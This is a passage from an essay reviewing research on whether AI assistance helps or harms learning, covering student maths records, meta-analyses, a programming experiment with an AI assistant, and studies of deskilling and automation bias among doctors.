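All three results fit the idea that people learn from the work they do themselves. This is a good explanation, but none of the experiments randomised that work, so nobody has tested it directly.

### Ten years of maths homework

Short experiments can't show what happens when students have chatbots at home for years. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of records from ALEKS, a maths program with more than four million students a year. This is the large analysis that *PAUSE* cites. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which sells ALEKS.

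The records don't show who used AI, so Rismanchian and colleagues compared two kinds of problem. A student can paste a word problem, such as one about mixing two liquids, into a chatbot and copy the answer. A graph problem is much harder to give to a chatbot, because she has to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. If students were using AI to avoid work, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to the time they spent on graph problems after ChatGPT came out.

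Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 26.9% in college, 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change in fifth grade. One would expect this pattern if AI were the cause, since older students are freer to use it. Before ChatGPT, the college and high-school students had been getting slightly slower on word problems relative to graph problems.

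Records from a college placement test in ALEKS suggest that students had not simply become quicker at word problems. Their relative time on these problems fell by 11.6% when they took the test unsupervised, but didn't fall when they were supervised.

To find out what students remembered, Rismanchian and colleagues looked at extra questions that the placement test inserts at random. In 6,698 answers from supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems over the same eleven quarters. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

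The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If 60% of students would otherwise have answered a question correctly, the odds are 1.5. A 25% fall lowers them to about 1.13, so 53% answer correctly. A loss of seven percentage points would matter, but the estimate is very imprecise, with a margin of error running from a loss of less than one point to about 14.

Rismanchian and colleagues argue that changes in the curriculum, the platform or the mix of students can't explain why scores fell in supervised tests and rose in unsupervised ones. That is too strong, because the two changes could have different causes. The rise suggests that students use AI during unsupervised tests, but the fall might have come from something else, such as weaker reading after the pandemic, which would hurt students more on word problems than on graphs. The homework times and test answers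 also come from separate sets of records, so the analysis doesn't show that the students who hurried through their homework were the ones who later got questions wrong. AI is still the simplest explanation for the whole pattern. However, the evidence for the change in study time is much stronger than the evidence for the loss of knowledge.

### Why the averages look so good

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, report much more favourable results. Fan cites one by Deng and colleagues that found an average gain of g = 0.7 from using ChatGPT. In another, Strohmaier and colleagues estimated a gain of 0.42 in mathematics education, with a plausible range of 0.13 to 0.72, but warned of substantial publication bias, which means favourable results are more likely to be published. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports that all 39 meta-analyses of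 AI in education found substantial benefits.

A meta-analysis can show a large gain in learning when there was none if it includes studies that tested students while they still had AI. In the Turkish experiment, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered test scores by 17%, so a study that recorded only the practice scores would have reported a gain. If AI improved students' work by one standard deviation while they used it but had no effect on what they could do alone, a meta-analysis of ten equally large studies, six of which allowed AI during the test, would show an average gain of 0.6 standard deviations when the true gain in learning was zero.

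*Research Syntheses on AI in Education Offer Limited Educational Insights* identifies the choice of outcome measures as a key weakness of these meta-analyses, but they have others. Patrick O'Neill, who teaches at a community college in Indiana, audited 14 of the 39 meta-analyses, and Barshay describes some of the studies behind them. In one, nursing students who spent three hours a week with an instructor using AI did better than students who had no study sessions at all. Another found that students felt less anxious after chatting with a bot, but anxiety isn't a measure of learning. O'Neill also found that two thirds of the calls for papers on AI in education specifically asked for research on its benefits, which may discourage researchers from submitting studies that found none.

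A journal has since retracted one widely cited meta-analysis of ChatGPT. Williamson, a critic quoted by TechSpot, doubted that researchers could have carried out and published dozens of good studies in the short time since ChatGPT's release. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* pools 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses and reports severe publication bias and extreme differences between studies. NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, quotes the paper's conclusion that AI may plausibly help people learn but that the evidence "does not warrant concrete recommendations". O'Neill is now doing his own meta-analysis, limited to well-designed experiments, and Barshay reports that the results look far less positive. AI may still help students on average, but a figure like 0.7 is poor evidence that it does.

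### Fifty-two studies out of 1,686

In AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University used a stricter standard. From a collection of 1,686 papers, they kept only the 52 that gave strong evidence about cause and effect. Many of the others had never tried to provide it. Of the 868 papers they considered in the latest round, only 201 were experiments or used a careful comparison group, and 32 of the 868 met the standard. A language model did much of the first sorting and may have excluded some good studies before anyone read them.

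Walker and colleagues conclude that AI seems better for learning when students use it to understand material than when they have it produce their work, though neither use helps consistently. This fits the idea that the effort of practice builds the skill. But the evidence on producing work is limited. In the latest round, it consists of the ALEKS records, Barcaui's surprise test, a coding experiment with 24 undergraduates, and the seven students who had AI write for them in Contractor and Reyes's experiment, which favoured AI overall. Barcaui's students could use ChatGPT however they liked to prepare a presentation, so another reviewer might have counted them as using it to understand the material. Reviewers who already know a study's result can classify it in a way that makes the pattern look clearer than it is.

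There is more evidence on using AI to understand material, but the results are mixed. In England, 344 students aged 14 and 15 studied two texts by taking notes, using a chatbot or doing both. Those who took notes, with or without the chatbot, understood and remembered more than those who only used the chatbot. The students nevertheless preferred the chatbot and thought it helped them more. The result roughly fits the practice explanation, because taking notes requires students to decide what matters and write it down.

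In a discrete mathematics course at an American university, 155 students got better homework scores when AI commented on their proofs, but they did no better on exams taken without it. The largest experiment with an AI tutor, by Oreopoulos and colleagues, involved 6,997 students in 20 American middle schools. The tutor gave hints and explanations but left the thinking to students, who worked more slowly, answered fewer questions and showed no overall gain on a later test.

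Some results are better. In Sierra Leone, 1,423 students spent eight weeks using Google's Gemini in half their maths lessons and scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than students who had only ordinary lessons. They worked in pairs, towards goals their teachers had set, and discussed the problems as a class, so the gain can't be attributed to the chatbot alone. Google also helped to run the experiment.

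The result that is hardest to fit with the practice explanation comes from Cao and colleagues, who gave 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5 on a set of tasks. Some students got the correct answer and an explanation immediately, while others first got encouragement, questions and hints. Those who saw the answer immediately did better on the later test, although those who got hints reported working harder. This may be because the AI was giving feedback on the students' own attempts. A student who has written 3/7 and then sees that the correct answer is 11/12 has an error to explain, which a student who asks for the answer before trying does not.

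## What do beginners in software and office jobs learn when AI does part of the work?

Programmers often discover their mistakes at once, because faulty code tends to crash or produce an error message. Someone who has AI write the code sees far fewer of these messages. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how this affects learning by randomly assigning 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar tool with or without an AI assistant.

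The tool was Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for the programming language Python. Trio lets a program work on one task while waiting for another. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs. One had to count off the seconds while other code ran, and the other had to look up records and handle missing ones. Everyone had instructions, some starting code and web search. Half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct solution if asked. Afterwards everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI.

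People who had the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67% (d = 0.738), according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but the gap is large either way. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second program, while everyone with AI completed it.

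These people were new to Trio but not to programming. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, and those without AI did better at every level of experience. However, six people in the group without AI had got full marks on an earlier test of this kind of programming, compared with three in the AI group, and this difference could explain a little of the gap.

The Middlebury students, by contrast, learned slightly more with the same model and time limit, perhaps because they had more reason to study. Shen and Tamkin told participants to finish as fast as they could and paid everyone $150 regardless of their quiz scores. Participants knew about the quiz but had little reason to prepare for it. A junior engineer with a deadline is probably more like these participants than like the Middlebury students.

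### What the error messages taught

The median participant without AI ran into three errors, and the median participant with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think this is why the group without AI learned more.

In Trio, a programmer who wants her program to pause for a second has to put the word "await" before the instruction to pause. If she forgets, the program continues without pausing, and Python displays a warning that the pause was never awaited. To get rid of the warning, she has to find out that without this word Python prepares the pause but doesn't carry it out. The quiz tested ideas like this one. If the assistant writes the line correctly, she never sees the warning and may not notice the word.

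The scores fit this explanation. The gap between the groups was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to find what was wrong with a piece of code, and smallest on questions about what code does. Both groups had read plenty of code, but only one had much practice repairing it. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this comparison, though, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

Some errors taught people nothing about Trio. The most common of these were mostly mistyped names, which people quickly corrected. In a pilot with 20 people, those without AI lost time on ordinary Python, such as formatting text, and the AI group was clearly faster. Shen and Tamkin then gave everyone hints about these points, and in the main experiment the AI group was no longer clearly faster. The assistant may therefore have saved people time mainly on difficulties that did not help them learn Trio.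 Similarly, people who typed out the AI's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it in, but scored about the same on the quiz.

### Six ways of using the same assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative AI debugging | Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
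| Progressive AI reliance | Asked a question or two, then let the AI write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| AI delegation | Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Hybrid code-explanation | Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Generation-then-comprehension | Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

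Weighted by group size, the average quiz score was about 33% for the twelve people in the first three rows and about 69% for the twelve in the last three, roughly the same as for people who had no AI. The high scorers took about 23 minutes on average, compared with 24 for the low scorers. So only half of the AI users seem to have learned less because they had the assistant, though they learned much less.

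But people chose how to use the assistant, and Anthropic accepts that the patterns don't show what caused the scores. Those who kept asking the AI to fix their code may have done so because they were already lost, in which case their 24% reflects their confusion rather than how they used the AI. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people.

Until the code was finished, those two worked almost exactly like the people who delegated everything, but then they asked the assistant about what it had written. If a larger experiment with random assignment found the same thing, it would show that a programmer can let AI write the code first and still learn from it, provided she goes back over the code afterwards.

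The quiz came straight after the programming, so it didn't measure how much either group would remember a month later. In a real job, an engineer may use the same library for months. Someone who scored 39% might learn the rest the next time she needed Trio, or she might have the assistant do that work too.

### Agents that do whole tasks

Many programmers now use coding agents, which can read a whole project, then write, run and fix the code. Shen and Tamkin didn't test agents but expect them to reduce learning further. Some of their participants spent several minutes writing a single question while rereading the instructions, and may have learned something from that. People would need to do less of this with an agent. An agent can also fix its own errors before the user sees them, so a programmer might never encounter the warning about "await".

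This prediction is reasonable, but the experiment offers little direct support for it. The closest pattern, AI delegation, included only four people. People who use an agent can also read the finished code and ask about it, as the two top scorers did, but they don't have to. If agents end up writing all the code that uses Trio, forgetting how "await" works will matter only to people who still have to judge whether that code is right.

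In *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026), system administrators, who keep an organisation's computers running, say they now spend more time correcting AI's solutions than devising their own. One estimated that AI completes "60 to 70%" of a task and that the rest still takes expertise. The paper warns that less hands-on practice may weaken this expertise, but it relies on what the administrators said about their work and did not test their skills.

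### What developers say about their own learning

For *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), Bastos and Ribeiro interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil. Most said they used AI only where they could check the result. One engineer, a year into her career, said she would never use it for something she had never done, because she couldn't tell whether the answer was right.

Juniors who kept to this rule would lose little, since AI would mostly be doing things they already knew how to do. But they said they also gave AI tasks that used outside libraries they didn't think worth studying, and for many programmers Trio would be one of those. Another junior, working on a financial project, let AI write a business rule he didn't understand. The client noticed the mistake, and the team had to undo the work. A third said he was "capable of anything" with AI but not without it.

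Most of the 13 thought they learned less deeply with AI. One said that what AI teaches is "much more forgettable" than what he would learn by making a mistake and hunting for the answer, which is close to Shen and Tamkin's explanation. Nearly all said that AI makes people dependent, and nearly all denied that they had become dependent themselves. They also thought employers now care more about whether a beginner can judge code than about whether she can write it. Bastos and Ribeiro call this a paradox, because people used to learn to judge code by writing it.

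Twelve of the 13 juniors had also stopped asking senior colleagues how to do things. They asked AI instead, then asked their seniors whether the result fitted the company's rules or the project's design. This may be a better use of a senior's time, but a senior who never hears the basic questions may not find out what a junior doesn't know.

A sample of thirteen people recruited mainly through personal contacts can't show how common any of this is. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026) asked 48 programmers to rate from one to five how well 26 statements described their work with AI and without it. Ratings fell most for searching documentation and forums, from 4.19 without AI to 2.46 with it. They also fell for going through code line by line with a debugger (3.92 to 2.69), talking problems through with colleagues (4.00 to 3.06) and breaking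 a large problem into parts (4.23 to 3.67). Ratings for writing code and for finding and fixing bugs hardly changed.

These programmers therefore feel that they fix as many bugs as before, but they trace faults through the code themselves less often. The people with AI in Shen and Tamkin's experiment missed out on the same kind of practice. However, only 14 of the 48 programmers surveyed had less than five years' experience, and on average those 14 reported almost no difference between working with AI and without it. Most of them had programmed without AI for no more than two years, so they may have had little basis for comparison. The survey is therefore better evidence of what experienced programmers have stopped doing than of what beginners fail to learn.

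### Competitive programmers

Researchers need to test people without AI to find out how years of practice with it affect their skill. Competitive programming offers such tests, because its most prestigious contests are supervised and ban AI. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces is a website where people practise programming problems and enter rated contests.

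Yao distinguishes two ways of practising with AI. It can replace a programmer's own effort by solving the problem for her, or supplement it by explaining and checking while she does the work. Codeforces doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao looked for possible signs of AI use in practice records: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick retries after a failure. Both ways of using AI could produce these signs.

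To tell them apart, Yao compared ordinary users with finalists from two contests, one for university teams and one for school students. Someone who had let AI do all their practice would be unlikely to reach those finals. Among ordinary users, those whose signs of AI use were one standard deviation stronger improved their Codeforces rating by 18 points less after ChatGPT came out. Among finalists, signs of AI use were not reliably linked to rating improvement.

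Among contestants at the university finals who had started competing after AI coding tools arrived, those whose practice had shifted further towards the AI-like pattern were on teams that solved more problems. Yao concludes that AI replaced practice for many ordinary users but supplemented it for the finalists.

This is plausible, but Yao never observed either way of practising. The loss among ordinary users is also small compared with the roughly 300 points that the average user gained over the period. The result from the university finals rests on 67 people and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055). The signs of AI use are doubtful too. They didn't appear suddenly when ChatGPT or the earlier coding assistant GitHub Copilot came out. Newer users were also no more likely than older ones to solve the easiest problems at the first attempt, although AI should have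 helped most with those. Yao acknowledges these problems and treats the findings as associations. The finalists may also have been good enough to do well however they practised.

Practising with a machine can build skill, as it has in chess. Yao notes that Gaessler and Piezunka found in 2023 that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. But a chess computer replaces the opponent, so players still have to choose their own moves, whereas a coding assistant can write the code that beginners would otherwise have to work out themselves.

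### Consultants doing data science

Office workers can also use AI to do work they have never learned. In spring 2024, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave data-science tasks to consultants in non-technical jobs at the Boston Consulting Group (*GenAI as an Exoskeleton*). The three tasks were to write Python code to clean up and combine two sets of customer data, answer questions about statistics, and predict football results. Each of the 487 consultants in the main analysis did two of the tasks, with 90 minutes for each. One group had GPT-4 and some training in using it, while the other had training in using Google and websites where programmers answer questions.

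Wiles and colleagues gave consultants coding, statistics and prediction tasks that were too hard for GPT-4 alone. Consultants who used it scored 49 percentage points higher than those without it on coding, 20 on statistics and 18 on prediction. In coding, they came within 14 points of the firm's data scientists, while the consultants without AI were 63 points behind. The consultants then answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and those who had used it earlier did no better than the rest. The researchers compare AI to an exoskeleton, which makes people stronger only while they wear it.

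Wiles and colleagues never asked anyone to clean another set of data without ChatGPT, so their study doesn't show whether the consultants could still do the tasks once they lost the AI. The five questions covered general knowledge, such as the chance of three heads in three coin tosses, and many consultants could presumably have answered them beforehand. Five questions of this kind could easily miss a modest gain in skill.

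The consultants with AI produced far better work, and they also did no worse on these questions than the others, who had spent their time searching the web and reading explanations. The two groups apparently learned the same amount, but nobody answered the five questions before the experiment, so it isn't clear whether either group learned anything. This is a much milder result than Shen and Tamkin's, in which people with AI learned less than people without it.

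The consultants who had just used GPT-4 judged its abilities less accurately than those who hadn't. When shown four problems that it couldn't solve, they rated its chances of success 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the others did.

### Support agents during outages

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) found signs that people can keep what they gain from AI. It studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who helped small American businesses with software problems by text chat. The company gave many of them a tool built on GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. The tool suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore. Agents with the tool solved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least skilled gained the most. After two months in the job, agents with the tool did as well as agents without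 it who had been there for more than six months.

The tool occasionally broke down for minutes or hours, which let Brynjolfsson and colleagues see how agents worked without it. Chats during these outages were still roughly 15% to 25% shorter than before agents had the tool, which suggests that the agents had learned from it and weren't merely relying on it. Agents who had used it for only a month were not much faster than before, but those who had used it for three months were.

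These figures may be unreliable, because chats were only about 10% to 15% shorter when the tool was working, and losing a useful tool shouldn't make people faster. Outages were rare, so the estimate is imprecise, and customers may have had different problems on those days. Some agents may also have still received suggestions, because outages didn't always affect everyone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could measure only how long these chats lasted, not whether the agent solved the problem. They are suitably cautious in the abstract, where they write that AI "may lead to worker learning".

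If the support agents did learn and the consultants didn't, repetition is the most obvious explanation. The consultants spent up to three hours on two unfamiliar tasks, such as cleaning up a set of customer data, and had no second chance to use what they saw. The agents used their tool for months, and half of their chats were about payroll and taxes or access to accounts. An agent who has seen the tool suggest the same question for twenty customers who can't log in will probably think of it herself the next time.

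The agents also kept practising without help. Even when the tool was working, it offered no suggestions in 30% to 40% of chats, and agents followed only 38% of the suggestions it did make, on average. They were also tested during outages on the job they had been practising, while the consultants answered general questions about data science. Finally, the agents' previous training had been poor. Managers could review only a few chats a week and often just told people to work faster, so even a mediocre suggestion during a chat may have taught agents more than their managers' feedback did.

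One finding suggests that people can also learn from work they don't do entirely themselves. The agents who got faster during outages were those who had followed the tool's suggestions most closely in their first month. Those who mostly ignored it showed no gain, though the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as their interest in improving. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that an agent who tries an unfamiliar reply learns from how the customer reacts. The company had trained the tool to favour the habits of its best agents, so following it was rather like copying an experienced colleague. This can work well for learning to talk to customers, even if pasting code is a poor way to learn Trio.

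A newer experiment, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), randomly gave customer-service agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba an AI assistant. Customer ratings rose most for the agents who started with the lowest ratings and fell for those who started with the highest. But the experiment didn't test whether the agents learned anything.

Recruiters fall somewhere between the consultants and the support agents. In *Resume-ing Control* (2026), two recruiters describe using ChatGPT to read up on a candidate's field and write the interview questions, and both knew they were giving up a chance to learn. Recruiters repeat the same kind of task, as support agents do, so after forty interviews with engineers they might still learn a good deal about software engineering, or they might still be reading out ChatGPT's questions without being able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

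## What is at stake in the training of doctors and lawyers?

A doctor who can't tell a good answer from a bad one may send a patient home with a blood clot, while a recruiter with the same problem may hire the wrong engineer. Doctors learn to judge diagnoses mostly at work, by making them under supervision.

Suppose a trainee in an emergency department sees a 34-year-old woman with a slight fever and chest pain that gets worse when she breathes in. The trainee decides it is pneumonia and tells a senior doctor, who asks what evidence there is against it. The trainee admits that the chest X-ray is clear and that the patient hardly coughs. The senior doctor asks about the patient's legs. One calf is swollen, but the patient had mentioned twisting her ankle, so the trainee had thought no more about it. They order a scan, which shows a clot in the lung. The trainee has learned that a clot can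 come with a fever and that she stops looking once she has an explanation she likes.

After many cases, a trainee doctor will have built up what Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, calls illness scripts. Each script links who is likely to get a disease with what it does to the body and the signs and symptoms it produces. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* describes clinical competence as the product of repeated problem-solving, friction and corrective feedback.

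Now suppose software reads the patient's notes and writes an assessment before the trainee speaks to anyone. It ranks a clot first and pneumonia second, and recommends the scan. The patient may get her scan sooner, which matters most that day. The trainee can still present the case, answer the senior's questions from the assessment and look at the result. But she never committed herself to pneumonia, so the scan doesn't correct anything she believed. The assessment has removed the step of making up her own mind, and without that step she probably learns much less from defending a diagnosis and seeing the outcome.

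### Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling

Writers on medical training name three risks. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice, which could happen to the senior doctor if she let the software assess chest pain for five years. Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because a machine did the work during training, which is the danger for the trainee. Mis-skilling is learning the machine's errors. If the software kept dismissing clots in patients with a fever, the trainee might come to do the same even when working without it.

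Sociologists were already writing about the deskilling of factory and office workers in the 1970s. The origin of the other two words is less clear. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Tyler Berzin and Eric Topol with introducing all three together in *The Lancet* in October 2025. But Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin had used the same three words that August in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, and they cited an earlier source.

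These terms don't match career stages neatly. As *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out, an experienced doctor may still have a weak illness script, or none, for a disease she rarely sees. She is a beginner at that disease and may remain one if AI always handles it for her. Doctors of any age can also learn a machine's errors.

### Colonoscopies in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence of deskilling in medicine is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The study covered four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark suspicious spots in the video. This software recognises images and does not generate text, so the study is not evidence about chatbots.

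Budzyń and colleagues looked only at examinations done without the software, in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. According to Sánchez, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. Allowing for the margin of error, this six-point fall could be as small as 1.6 points or as large as 10.5.

A fall of that size would matter to patients, but the study was observational, and Sánchez notes that the season, a change in the kinds of patients or some other trend could explain the result. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences, but three months is too short to show whether it lasts. The doctors may also have kept their skill but looked less carefully when the software was off.

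Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. Six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The table shows how often doctors found adenomas (Polish figures) or any polyp of at least five millimetres (Norwegian figures). Because these measures differ, only the changes along each row are comparable.

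| Doctors | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the doctors neither lost nor gained skill. But for the experienced group, the margin of error is wide enough to include a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is not much smaller than the fall in the Polish study. The two studies therefore don't clearly contradict each other.

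The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret. Their overall detection rate was higher in the last phase than in the first, mainly because the four doctors with the highest rates at the start were doing most of the examinations by then. They did 420 of the 476 in the last phase, and the other three did 25 or fewer each. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors, the rise disappeared. On average, these doctors were 17 months further into the trial in the last phase than in the first. If beginners normally improve over that time, the flat result could be a sign of never-skilling, but otherwise it is harmless. The trial had no group of beginners who worked without the software throughout, so its data can't distinguish between these possibilities.

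Another small study points the other way. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reviewed the past records of six doctors and found that those trained with detection software later did better on quality measures than those trained conventionally. With so few doctors, one or two talented trainees could produce that result.

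Sánchez hypothesises that a chatbot may harm doctors' skills more than software that draws a box around a suspicious spot on a screen. A doctor can check a marked spot by looking at it, but to check a written diagnosis she has to do much of the reasoning needed to reach it. She may therefore be more inclined to skip the check, and would miss more practice if she did. Colonoscopy also differs from using a chatbot in that doctors watch the same video with or without the software, so they still practise most of the task.

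### When the advice is wrong

Researchers have tested how doctors respond to bad advice from a language model more often than whether doctors lose skill. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

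Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for their reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. That gap is an average over six cases, and the flawed advice had planted errors in only three. If the errors did harm only in those three cases, the loss there was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that these doctors would have done better by themselves. It also can't show that the course was useless, because everyone had taken it.

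*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares 46 doctors' answers with and without a language model. They got 70.8% of cases right alone and 82.6% with the model. When a doctor had been right and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the correct answer about 65% of the time. Doctors resisted 92% of this wrong advice when it came without a supporting citation, but only 35% when it came with one. Citations also raised their acceptance of correct advice from 34% to 77%.

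Doctors here seem to have taken a citation as a sign that they didn't need to check the answer, even though a citation should make checking easier. The researchers got this result by sorting the model's answers by whether they had a citation, and the answers with citations may have been more convincing in other ways too.

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, gave 25 multiple-choice questions to 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main hospital placements. Students with no explanation got 21% right, those with correct AI explanations got 23%, and those with misleading ones got 9%, according to a news article on the trial (Solan, 2026). Both kinds of explanation raised students' confidence by about half a point on a three-point scale.

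Teng and colleagues conclude that false explanations do more harm than true ones do good, but the scores give some reason for doubt. Such questions usually offer about five options, so students without help were doing little better than guessing. In the misleading group, 70% of the wrong answers, or about 64% of all answers, were the option that the explanation supported. If students had followed the correct explanations just as readily, they would have scored well above 23%. Perhaps the correct explanations didn't point to an option as clearly. The experiment is good evidence that a plausible explanation can lead beginners to a particular wrong answer, but weaker evidence that correct explanations don't help them.

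Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, had 185 second-year students rank possible diagnoses for a case, then consult a chatbot and rank them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than students whose accuracy hadn't changed, so they noticed the influence but apparently not whether it had helped. The weakest students gained most. No comparison group reconsidered the case without AI, so some of the gain might have come from thinking again.

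Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers rated only 19.8% of the images correctly, and the most experienced 45.5%. When it was right, every group rated about 80% correctly. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of software in clinical use, so hospitals shouldn't expect losses this large. But the most experienced readers had presumably built their skill by reading many images without AI. Trainees who now read fewer images that way may gain less of this protection, though the experiment didn't examine how the radiologists had trained.

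In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. Trainees have always picked up mistakes from their seniors, but one consultant's bad habit reaches only the people she teaches. A widely used AI system could spread the same mistake across many hospitals at once.

None of these experiments measured mis-skilling, though writers on the subject often cite results like these as evidence of it. Researchers would have to show that doctors who had accepted an AI's error repeated it later, on a new patient and without the AI, because a doctor may follow a bad recommendation once and soon forget it.

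Warnings can make doctors more careful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in AI use saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of them wrong. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The improvement is useful for patients, but the doctors may have learned only to trust the other models instead of ChatGPT.

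### Following students over time

Trials of AI as a study aid give a more favourable impression. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, the meta-analysis mentioned earlier, combined 12 trials of learning aids based on language models, with 955 students, and found a gain in theoretical knowledge of 0.53 standard deviations (plausible range 0.13 to 0.94). The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low, partly because most of the trials they reviewed had a high risk of bias.

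In trials that measured confidence, it rose by 0.91 standard deviations, well above the gain in knowledge. Confidence and knowledge were not measured in all the same trials, so this doesn't prove that students became overconfident, but it resembles the pattern in Teng and colleagues' experiment. None of the 66 trials in the review measured how students later behaved with real patients or how those patients fared. The review also excluded qualified doctors training in a specialty. We can therefore infer little from the 0.53 about the trainee in the emergency department, who knows what a blood clot is but has to recognise one in a patient.

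Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking*, studied a situation closer to hers. They followed 372 Chinese medical students through 12 months of hospital placements, in which senior doctors supervised their use of AI diagnostic tools. Students who took part in more AI-assisted diagnosis at the start scored higher on critical thinking a year later, after allowing for their earlier scores. A one-standard-deviation difference in participation was associated with a difference of 0.24 in critical thinking.

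Never-skilling would predict the opposite, but Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* that the scores came from questionnaires in which students rated themselves. No student had to diagnose a patient without AI. Keener students may also have used the tools more and developed faster for other reasons. The link was weaker among students who cared more about getting good results than about learning.

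Ong and colleagues suggest that supervision might explain why Yang's students seemed to benefit and Teng's did not. A senior who asks why the software might be wrong gives a student the chance to defend her own view. This explanation is plausible, but every student in Yang's study had supervision, so the study can't show what would have happened without it. The two studies also differ in their students, their tools and what they measured.

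### Two banana skins

Law students also learn from outcomes, but mostly from other people's. They read decided cases and try to work out why similar facts led to different results.

In *Goddard v. Boston & Maine Railroad* (1901), the highest court in Massachusetts ruled against a passenger who had slipped on a banana skin on a station platform. Ten years later, in *Anjou v. Boston Elevated Railway*, another passenger won after slipping on a banana skin at a station. A student who reads both cases has to work out why the outcomes differed. In the earlier case, someone leaving the train might have dropped the skin a minute before. In the later one, the skin was dry, gritty, black and trampled flat. Its condition mattered because it suggested how long the skin had been there, and so whether the staff should have found and removed it.

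Then a client slips on a fresh grape that a shop assistant has just dropped. A student who remembers only that customers win when the fruit is old and lose when it is fresh will advise the client to give up, but one who understands why age mattered will see that it may not matter here, because the shop's own employee created the danger. An AI could explain all this to the student in a paragraph, perhaps correctly, but she would not practise deciding which facts made the difference when two cases seem to conflict. Junior lawyers do the same work when a partner asks for a memo on a point of law, as the insurance analyst did with her five trials.

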